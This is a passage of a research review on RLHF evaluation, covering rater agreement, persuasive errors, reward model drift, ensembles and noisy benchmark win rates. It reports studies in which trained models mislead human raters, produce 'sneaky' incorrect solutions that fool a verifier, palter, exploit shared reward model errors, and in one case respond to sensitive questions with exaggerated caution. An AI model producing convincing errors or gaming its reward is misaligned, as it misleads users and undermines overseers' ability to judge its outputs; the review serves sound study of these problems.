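In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code behind these experiments. During training, the software cut each prompt to a few hundred tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. In a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passage. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still earn rewards for answers that sounded convincing.

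They then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model (Llama 3.1), reasoning before each answer, and full passages for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they removed the passage information again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the policy's reward no longer rose at the expense of its accuracy, so the newer model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference.

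Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design, arguing that human evaluators also work with limited information. This is true of some evaluations, but a developer who wanted a policy to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute only how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

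The criticism undermines the claim that standard RLHF has an effect of this size, but it weakens the finding about raters much less. The raters had the full passage, and they made more errors on the trained policy's outputs, whatever had made those outputs misleading. The replication didn't include human raters or the task-specific reward. The programming result is also better supported, although the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

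### Which features mislead raters?

Wen and colleagues' policies changed in several ways at once, so their experiment can't show which features caused the results. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, isolated one feature by giving five models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves.

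| Tone of the responses | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the response styles in opposite orders by number of errors. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about 57% of the errors in cautious responses and 9% of those in assertive ones.

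The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone and knew what they were testing. The cautious responses were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims, and the table leaves out refusals, which were much more common with the cautious instruction. These problems could explain some of the difference in true error rates, but not why crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive responses.

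Hosking and colleagues measured agreement in an earlier experiment, where Gwet's AC1 ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. They didn't report agreement separately for assertive and cautious responses. If crowdworkers who miss an error all mark the response as correct, a more assertive tone should increase their agreement, but this remains untested.

When the models used complex language, crowdworkers found about as many factual errors as they did in simple language, but they overlooked repetition. They marked 3.2% of the complex responses as repetitive, while the researchers marked 15.2%. Longer responses received higher quality scores until repetition became a problem, but the experiment didn't vary length on its own, so the longer responses may have been more useful. The evidence on formatting is even less direct. AI judges praised the professional presentation of a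 flawed investor pitch, but that study didn't compare it with a plainer version of the same pitch.

Fluency is harder to study, because better models tend to write more fluently and make fewer errors. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) warned in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* that errors were becoming subtler as models improved. They developed Scarecrow, a method in which trained crowdworkers mark each problem in a paragraph and explain it. The problems an individual crowdworker marked were usually real, but each crowdworker missed most of the problems that others found. One person marked only 14% of the text that the other nine had marked as mathematical errors, and 9% of what they had marked as self-contradictions.

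Because of these misses, agreement can be high even when nobody is being persuaded. If each rater has a 14% chance of noticing an error, two independent raters will both miss it 74% of the time and agree 76% of the time. With ten raters, the chance that at least one notices it is 78%, which is why Dou and colleagues used ten per paragraph. A majority vote would discard most of that benefit, because the one or two raters who noticed the error would be outvoted.

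The Scarecrow detection rates combine text from several models and from people, so we can't conclude from them that errors in better text are harder to find. The study did show that sampling settings can greatly affect how many errors readers mark. When GPT-3 always chose the most probable next token, readers marked more errors in its text than in text from the much smaller GPT-2 XL. When a penalty for repeating words was added, they marked about as few as in human writing. Some of that improvement was surely real, since repetition is a fault. But we can't tell from the number of marked errors how many less visible ones remained.

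Training on human preferences may favour the features that mislead raters. In Hosking and colleagues' data, assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was also more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. The models differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that RLHF was the cause. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared the same model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top score for satisfaction, and scores that uniform would raise raw agreement by themselves. The responses also contained more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with selective but true statements).

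More recent experiments suggest that language models can be persuasive whether or not they are right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether people are easier to persuade of true claims than of false ones. True claims had a smaller advantage when a language model made the argument than when a person did. In conversations with language models, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their initial answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. The experiments involved conversations rather than rating tasks, but raters judging answers on unfamiliar subjects are in much the same position as the less confident participants.

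### When training makes outputs easier to judge

Training can also change a policy's style in ways that help or hinder raters. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a policy only to reach correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

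The researchers then trained a policy to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. Each round had two stages:

1. The small model, called the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The policy practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a high reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a high reward for incorrect solutions that did so.

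The sneaky solutions became training examples for the verifier in the next round, which made it harder to fool. By the end, the policy solved substantially more problems than the original policy, and contractors judged its helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the original's. It still solved fewer problems than the policy trained only on correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

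In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, so their improvement can't be a side effect of the policy being right more often. Without that balance, even contractors who approved every solution would have seemed to improve as the policy did.

In a smaller pilot, contractors became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions as training progressed. The ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If the result holds, the same process produced one style that made errors easier to see and another that made them harder to see. Both roles rewarded the policy for convincing the verifier, but one rewarded it for being right and the other for being wrong.

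Training on correctness alone harmed human judgement in this study but did little harm in Wen and colleagues' study. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators minutes rather than seconds and let programmers run tests, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study reports how agreement changed. Unintelligible solutions should lower agreement because raters have to guess, so a developer who monitored agreement would probably notice the problem. Persuasive errors are more dangerous because they can raise agreement.

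Whether persuasion helps raters also depends on how the arguments are presented to them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. In a debate, two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers. In the other format, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

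| Judges' accuracy | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and selecting the one most likely to convince a judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, more persuasive models raised its accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancy. In a debate, persuasiveness helped the model with the correct answer more than its opponent. In consultancy, it helped most when the model was arguing for the wrong answer, and there was no opponent to point out the flaws to the judge.

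A rater who scores one output at a time is closer to a judge in consultancy than in debate. A rater who compares two outputs doesn't necessarily get the benefit of debate either, because both outputs may contain the same mistake and neither was written to criticise the other. In the debates, software also marked which quotations really came from the story, a check that many evaluations lack. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a model could invent a version of the story that supported its answer.

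The human judges were selected partly by how well they agreed with one another, to avoid using the correct answers to choose them. The 88% accuracy suggests that this did little harm here. But if outputs misled most people in the same way, selecting by agreement would remove the judges who noticed the errors.

### Telling the two cases apart

Rising agreement is good news if raters have become better at separating right outputs from wrong ones. To find out, a developer needs outputs with known answers from both the old policy and the new one, and can then calculate separately how often raters approve the right outputs and how often they approve the wrong ones.

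| When agreement rises and raters approve… | The likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| fewer wrong outputs, and no fewer right ones | The new policy's outputs are easier to judge |
| the same share of wrong outputs and the same share of right ones | The mix of outputs has changed, for example because fewer are wrong |
| more wrong outputs | The raters share an error, or have become more lenient |

If raters have become more lenient, they will also approve more of the old policy's wrong outputs when they judge them again alongside the new ones.

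The wrong outputs need to come from the policy itself. Inserting errors into good outputs usefully tests whether raters are paying attention, but it can miss this problem. A policy trained on human approval has learned to avoid the errors that raters notice, so its remaining errors may be much harder to find than inserted ones. Reusing test items from an older model has the same weakness.

Large effects can be detected with few examples. With one rating per output and the usual 5% significance level, about 100 wrong outputs from each policy give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 40% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes nearly 400 from each policy. However, wrong outputs become scarce as a policy improves. Kirchner and colleagues drew 128 solutions to each problem, and for around a third of the problems the solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

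Asking raters how confident they are is easier but less dependable. In Khan and colleagues' debates, discarding judgements made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, however, raters who approved wrong answers were more likely to say they were completely confident when the model had been trained with RLHF. Confidence is therefore least useful when the outputs are persuasive and nobody presents the opposing case.

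Known answers can come from software tests, reference texts or experts with plenty of time. Even when people are rating helpfulness or tone, many responses contain factual claims. A developer can have experts check those claims in a sample of responses, tell a second group of raters which claims are false, and see whether that group still prefers the new policy.

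## What happens to a reward model as the policy changes during training?

A reward model can become less reliable during training because the policy starts to produce outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. The outputs may also become closer in quality, which makes them harder for anyone to rank. Both changes lower agreement between the reward model and human raters, but the second would lower it even if the reward model were perfect.

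### How the outputs change

Even with a KL penalty, a policy trained for thousands of steps produces text that the early policy would rarely have written. Raters compared only the early policy's outputs, so the reward model's training data contains no labels for text like the later policy's.

Meta's labels for its Llama 2 chat models suggest that the outputs also become harder to tell apart. Raters made about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, while Meta kept replacing the models with better ones. For each comparison, raters recorded how much better the preferred answer was. The share they called "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose sharply over time, and the share they called "significantly better" fell. Meta's explanation is that two good answers are hard to separate. But Meta also made the prompts harder over time and added new annotators, so improvement in the models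 may not account for the whole change. On the other hand, near-ties became more common even though Meta drew the two answers in each comparison from different versions of the model to keep them diverse.

Training can also make a policy's answers to the same prompt more alike. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic who trained an assistant with RLHF in 2022 warned that the method tends to make outputs less varied. To offset this, they collected comparisons from several stages of training at once.

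### The most a reward model can agree with people

A reward model that always gives the better output a higher score still can't match every human label, because some of the labels are wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater picks the better of two outputs 73% of the time when the quality gap is 1, so this reward model matches a single rater's label 73% of the time. At that gap, two raters match each other 61% of the time, so a reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

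| Quality gap | Highest possible match with one label | $1/(2p-1)^2$ | Raters needed for a majority to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 16.7 | 45 |

The third column gives a rule of thumb for how many labels are needed. A vote for the better output counts as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1, so if each rater is right with probability $p$, the average vote is $2p-1$. The random error in an average of $n$ votes shrinks with the square root of $n$, so the number of votes needed to distinguish the average from zero grows roughly as $1/(2p-1)^2$. By this rule, recovering a preference takes about ten times as many labels at a gap of 0.5 as at a gap of 2. The exact majority calculation gives a factor of fifteen, because individual votes also vary more when the gap is small.

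Developers don't know the quality gaps, but they can estimate the ceiling from how often two raters agree. If raters agree on a share $A$ of comparisons, the highest possible match with one rater is about

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 80% gives a ceiling of 89%, and agreement of 65% gives a ceiling of 77%. Summarisation labels have covered that whole range, depending on which policies produced the pair. (The formula assumes that every pair has the same gap. If gaps vary, the ceiling is somewhat lower.)

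A falling test score may therefore reflect harder pairs rather than a worse reward model. If the reward model picks the better output with probability $a$ and a rater does so with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability $ap + (1-a)(1-p)$. Suppose that a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons drops from 75% to 68% while agreement between raters drops from 73% to 61%. Setting $a = p$ in the formula gives the agreement between two raters, so $p$ has fallen from 84% to 73%. This is also the highest accuracy the reward model could reach by always picking the better output. Solving for $a$ shows that the reward model picked the better output in 87% of the earlier pairs and 88% of the later ones, so it hasn't become worse.

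Meta's results show how much a reward model's overall accuracy can depend on the mix of pairs in the test set. Its helpfulness reward model matched the human choice in 80.7% of test comparisons that raters called "significantly better", 67.5% of those they called "better", 60.9% of those they called "slightly better" and 54.7% of those they called "negligibly better" or unsure. A test set with equal numbers of these four kinds of pair would give an overall accuracy of 66%. If their shares changed to 10%, 20%, 35% and 35%, in that order, overall accuracy would fall to 62%, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of pair stayed the same.

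Testing the reward model on the original comparisons avoids this problem but can't detect drift. Neither the reward model nor the test pairs change during the run, so its accuracy on those pairs stays the same even if it scores the current policy's outputs inaccurately.

### Reward models that stop agreeing with each other

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models that look equally good before the policy is trained still agree once training has changed the policy. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels, again varying the seed, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy on held-out data.

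| Parameters in the reward model | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue | Factual consistency of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

All 25 reward models did well enough on the usual test that a developer could have picked any of them. Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries of each post from the current policy and measured the rank correlation between the scores that pairs of reward models gave them. The correlation fell during training, and fell most when the KL penalty was weak. It was substantially lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those with the same seed.

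Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the fall in correlation to distribution shift. In their account, the labels did not determine how a reward model should score outputs unlike the labelled ones, so models with different seeds scored them differently. But a narrower spread in output quality could also lower the correlation, as it can for AI judges, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

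Other results are harder to explain by a narrower spread. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of several samples, reward models with a different pretraining seed gave the winners significantly lower scores than the first model had. Selection explains some of this gap, since any noisy scorer overrates the outputs it ranks first. However, other reward models with the same pretraining seed as the first scored the winners higher than those with different seeds did, so some errors must have come from pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the average score from a larger reward model sometimes fell while the score being optimised kept rising. Making outputs more alike would not by itself move the two averages in opposite directions.

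The Anthropic researchers found a similar divergence. They split their human comparisons into two halves and fitted a reward model to each, then trained policies against one and used the other only for checking. The two gave similar scores early in training, but later the one used for training gave higher scores. Both had learned from the same kind of data and could share errors, so the gap may understate how inflated the training scores were. The researchers also found that score differences predicted crowdworkers' choices less reliably among high-scoring outputs, which are the outputs that training pushes the policy towards.

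The policy moved beyond the labels faster on some kinds of prompt than on others. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, its scores reached the top of the range in the comparison data, but on ordinary requests for help they stayed well within it. Some earlier policies had responded to almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. An average over all prompts could hide this kind of problem.

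According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), rewording two answers without changing their meaning can reverse a reward model's preference between them, if the rewordings are deliberately chosen.

### Why more labels from the old policy may not help

A developer might hope to solve the problem by collecting many more comparisons before training starts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this can fail even with unlimited data. Their explanation has two parts:

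- *Covariate shift* means that the inputs change while the rule for labelling them stays the same. People's preferences are constant, but the outputs they would be judging are different.
- A *misspecified* model can't represent the true rule exactly, whatever its parameters. Fitting it closely to one set of outputs may make it less accurate on another.

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}}(\theta)$ be the reward model's expected loss on comparisons from the early policy when its parameters are $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta)$ its expected loss on comparisons from the current one. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice.) Fitting to early comparisons leads towards $\theta^\circ$, while training needs $\theta^*$:

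$$\theta^\circ = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{early}}(\theta), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta)$$

By definition, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^\circ) \geq \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^*)$. More labels from the early policy bring the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target once the policy has changed.

For example, suppose that summaries improve with length up to 100 words and get worse beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. If the early policy writes summaries of 40 to 100 words, the reward model learns that longer is better and ranks every pair correctly. Training then pushes the policy to write 120 to 160 words, where the same rule ranks every pair wrongly. A million more labels on short summaries would make the developer more certain of the slope without correcting this error.

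If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for both policies, and enough varied early comparisons would identify them. Larger reward models may come closer to this but don't seem to remove the problem. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, reward models with different pretraining seeds still scored the selected outputs differently at all three model sizes.

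### When the scores barely differ

A reward model can rank a policy's outputs perfectly and still be a poor guide for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of training depends on the *reward variance*, which is how much the scores differ among outputs that the policy is likely to produce for one prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

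This definition includes the policy, so the same reward model can have a high variance with one policy and a low variance with another. Suppose two policies each produce three equally likely answers, and the reward model gives the first policy's answers scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and the second's 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. The reward model may rank both sets correctly, but the variance is 1,600 times smaller for the second policy.

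Low variance slows training because reinforcement learning makes above-average outputs more likely, and no output is far above average when they all score about the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance. In the example, that raises the minimum time about twelvefold, all else being equal. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported its predictions. In some of them, training with a higher-variance reward model produced a better policy than training with the true reward.

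As a policy's answers to a prompt become more alike, the variance of their rewards shrinks. The spread in their quality, a similar quantity that limits agreement between raters, shrinks too. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would restore the variance but enlarge the reward model's errors by the same factor.

### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to label the current policy's outputs and refit the reward model. Meta did this while training five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2, because it expected the reward model's accuracy to fall quickly on outputs from a new version. The reward model's scores continued to track people's quality ratings, and Meta saw no divergence from a second reward model trained on public data. Meta suggests that the repeated updates helped. But it did not train a comparison version without fresh labels, and having more data also improved the reward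 models.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports the idea with a theoretical bound on how far the results of RLHF can fall short. Collecting comparisons closer to the current policy's outputs can shrink the part of the bound that comes from the reward model's mismatch. The analysis gives no estimate of how many labels to collect.

New labels are expensive, and they may be less reliable than the old ones if the new outputs are closer in quality or contain more convincing mistakes. Discarding the old data can also be a mistake. Meta trained its third version only on samples from the second, and the third became worse at writing rhymes, so later versions also used the best samples from earlier ones. The Anthropic researchers likewise mixed new comparisons with old ones each time they retrained their reward models.

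### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* scores each output with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the mean or median. If the models make different mistakes, an output that one of them scores too high will usually get a lower score from the others.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five. They used 3-billion-parameter reward models to select the best of several summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original policy. The win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members had the same pretraining seed, and 90% when the seeds differed. The larger reward model was trained on the same labels, so it could share the ensemble's errors. When a language model not trained on those labels judged the outputs instead, ensembles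 still won more often than single models, but this judge identified more cases than the larger reward model did where training had made the outputs worse.

Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, though the summaries raters preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less useful.

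Each member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved so far from the labelled data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Disagreement between reward models can therefore reveal outputs on which their errors differ, but not a shared error that the policy has learned to exploit. A later review, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), also concludes that ensembles, and averaging the weights of several reward models, help when the outputs change but leave weaknesses that a policy can exploit.

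### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new labels. They refit the reward model to the old comparisons, but give more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. For a pair of outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{current}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{early}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{early}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

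If the current policy is three times as likely as the policy that generated the data to produce each of the two outputs in a comparison, that comparison counts nine times as much. With enough data, this weighting recovers the best reward model parameters for the current policy. In practice, a few comparisons can receive enormous weights and dominate the result.

In the main experiment, a strong reward model, instead of people, labelled the training data and judged the final outputs. A 1-billion-parameter policy won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries after ordinary RLHF and 73.6% with the new method, averaged over three runs. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging, the win rates were 57.0% and 70.4%, respectively.

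It's less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement, because the method also resets part of the training algorithm and measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately in single runs.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| With the reset only | 60.0% |
| With the new KL penalty only | 67.5% |
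| Full method, one reweighted refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two reweighted refits | 71.7% |

The new KL penalty alone produced about two-thirds of the total gain. To limit the weights, Ackermann and colleagues also raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. The old comparisons therefore counted almost equally, so reweighting probably explains little of the rest of the gain. Weights much closer to the theoretical ones would test the theory better but make the estimates noisier.

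The method also requires the probability that the early policy gave to every labelled output, which developers may not have for public data. And it can't provide information that the old comparisons lack. If no labelled summary is longer than 100 words, reweighting can't reveal that 150 words is too long.

### Several raters per pair, or different pairs

When noisy labels are the main problem, developers can have several people label each pair. At a quality gap of 1, the majority of three raters picks the better output 82% of the time, compared with 73% for one rater. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, agreement was 72% with single labels and 77% with the majority label of three people.

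If each pair gets three labels, a fixed budget covers only a third as many pairs. A reward model pools information across thousands of comparisons and can train well even if some labels are wrong, so covering more pairs will often be better for training. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where they raise the accuracy ceiling and let developers estimate it. They don't correct errors that most raters share.

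Another option is to keep only the pairs on which raters agree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested this with the same summarisation data. Four reward models were each fitted to 2,000 comparisons, chosen for high agreement, low agreement, a balanced range of agreement, or at random. The balanced set gave the most accurate reward model on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set gave the least accurate. When policies were trained with the four reward models, the balanced set also led to the most overlap with reference summaries, and the low-agreement set to the least.

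Gooding and Mansoor also compared each reward model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Pairs used for training | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
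| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The balanced set did best on coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge, but did much worse than the high-agreement set on factual consistency. The random set had the highest average across the four qualities. The evidence is therefore strong only against training entirely on low-agreement pairs. It doesn't show that a balanced selection is better than a random one, especially since the two sets had similar ranges of agreement.

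Removing every close pair would still be a mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one label gives about the size of the quality gap is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a gap of zero and 0.10 for a gap of 2. Close pairs help the reward model learn how much each difference matters, but a set of only near-ties has almost no examples of one output being clearly better. If the policy later produces outputs that are close in quality, a reward model fitted only to easy pairs will have had little training on the comparisons it most needs to get right.

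Developers can also train a reward model on how strongly raters preferred one answer to another. Meta trained its reward model to score two answers further apart when raters had called one much better. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to as much as 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs but stayed at about 54.5% on "negligibly better" pairs.

### A reward that stayed calibrated

Reward models don't always become less reliable as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a much larger model as the judge. The judge estimated the probability that each answer's final result was correct, without seeing the right answer, and that probability was the reward. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then left it unchanged.

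A reward is calibrated if its scores match the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be correct. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by score and averaged the difference between each group's mean score and the share correct. The error was 0.074 over 25,600 answers from the changing policy, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model but using its ordinary next-word probabilities.

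Those two averages show which judge was better calibrated, but not whether either got worse during training. The difference between the average reward and the policy's true accuracy is more relevant, and it stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 steps, even as the policy changed. The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as with a reward based on the correct answers, and its average response grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens.

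Checkable answers probably make this easier. An answer's correctness doesn't depend on how the policy writes it, and a capable judge can work through the problem instead of relying on features that used to correlate with good answers. Correct and incorrect answers also remain clearly different as the policy improves, whereas two good essays may differ only slightly. Agnihotri and Kapoor could also measure the judge's errors throughout the run because they could check every answer automatically. A developer who rewards helpfulness would need new human labels to do the same.

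The judge's calibration was worse on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original policy mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, so it could be useful for training even though its probabilities were too high. Even with easier problems, 57% of the groups of eight answers to the same problem were either all right or all wrong, which gave the policy no consistent signal to learn from.

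The main result comes from one small policy, one training run and one subject, and 100 steps may be too few for training to expose the judge's weaknesses. The judge also can't necessarily check every answer that software can. In a separate test on fixed programming answers, only 74% of those the uncalibrated judge scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 87% in mathematics. The judge read the programs without running them, so it could miss faults that appear only with unusual inputs.

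## What does this do to comparisons of models on human-rated benchmarks?

When raters make more mistakes about one model than about another, the model that is harder to judge scores closer to 50% than it should. This makes a strong model look weaker than it is and a weak one look stronger. Two models can swap places in a ranking even though the raters favour neither.

### Random errors pull win rates towards 50%

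Many benchmarks compare each model's outputs with those of a fixed baseline and report how often the model wins. Suppose that a model's output is truly better on a share $w$ of prompts, and that raters pick the wrong output at random on a share $e$ of them. The model's recorded wins are the true wins that raters get right plus the true losses that they get wrong:

$$\text{observed win rate} = w(1-e) + (1-w)e = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1-2e)$$

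| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Verdicts that raters flip | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Observed win rate | 66% | 58% | 42% |
| Agreement between two raters | 82% | 58% | 58% |
| Comparisons needed to show a difference from 50% | 75 | 305 | 305 |

(The last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.)

Models A and B are equally good, but B appears eight points worse. B also needs about four times as many comparisons as A to show that it beats the baseline, because its observed win rate is half as far from 50%. A worse model that truly wins 65% of the time, with 10% of verdicts flipped, would score 62% and rank above B. The same errors give Model C, which usually loses, a 12-point advantage.

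If raters' errors are independent, a researcher can estimate the true win rate from the agreement $A$ between two raters:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{observed win rate} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2A - 1}}$$

The correction gives 70% for both A and B only if the researcher uses each model's own agreement figure. If the researcher uses the two models' average agreement of 70% instead, it gives 75% for A and 63% for B, which widens the false difference between them.

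Some evaluations don't need the correction. If a developer wants to know how often a typical user will choose B's answer over the baseline's, the uncorrected 58% is the right figure, even though it includes raters' mistakes.

### Errors that don't cancel

Averaging over many prompts shrinks random errors in numerical scores, which is why AI judges can rank models almost identically while disagreeing about single outputs. Averaging helps less with win rates, because with more prompts the estimate for Model B still settles at 58% instead of the true 70%. But the estimate stays on the correct side of 50% as long as raters flip fewer than half of the verdicts.

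Rater errors that favour one style can make the worse model appear better. Suppose a polished model is truly better on 45% of prompts, but raters wrongly give it 20% of the comparisons it should lose and deny it 5% of those it should win. Its observed win rate is 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.20, or about 54%. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 64%, and a careful researcher would draw no conclusion. With 10,000, it runs from about 53% to 55%, and the researcher would confidently but wrongly conclude that the polished model is better.

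The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems, has faced an error of this kind. Some systems produce several candidate translations and use an automatic quality measure to choose one, so they may score better on automatic measures than their translations deserve. The organisers warned of this bias in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) and replaced the automatic ranking with one based on human ratings. A larger test set would not have removed the bias, because the advantage applies to every sentence.

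### GDPval: experts who agree 71% of the time

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs, from 44 occupations. Experts compared each model's work with that of a human professional. Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average. The experts weren't told which model they were judging, but they may sometimes have guessed, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

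Two verdicts score 1 for agreement if they match, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if only one is a tie. By this measure, agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

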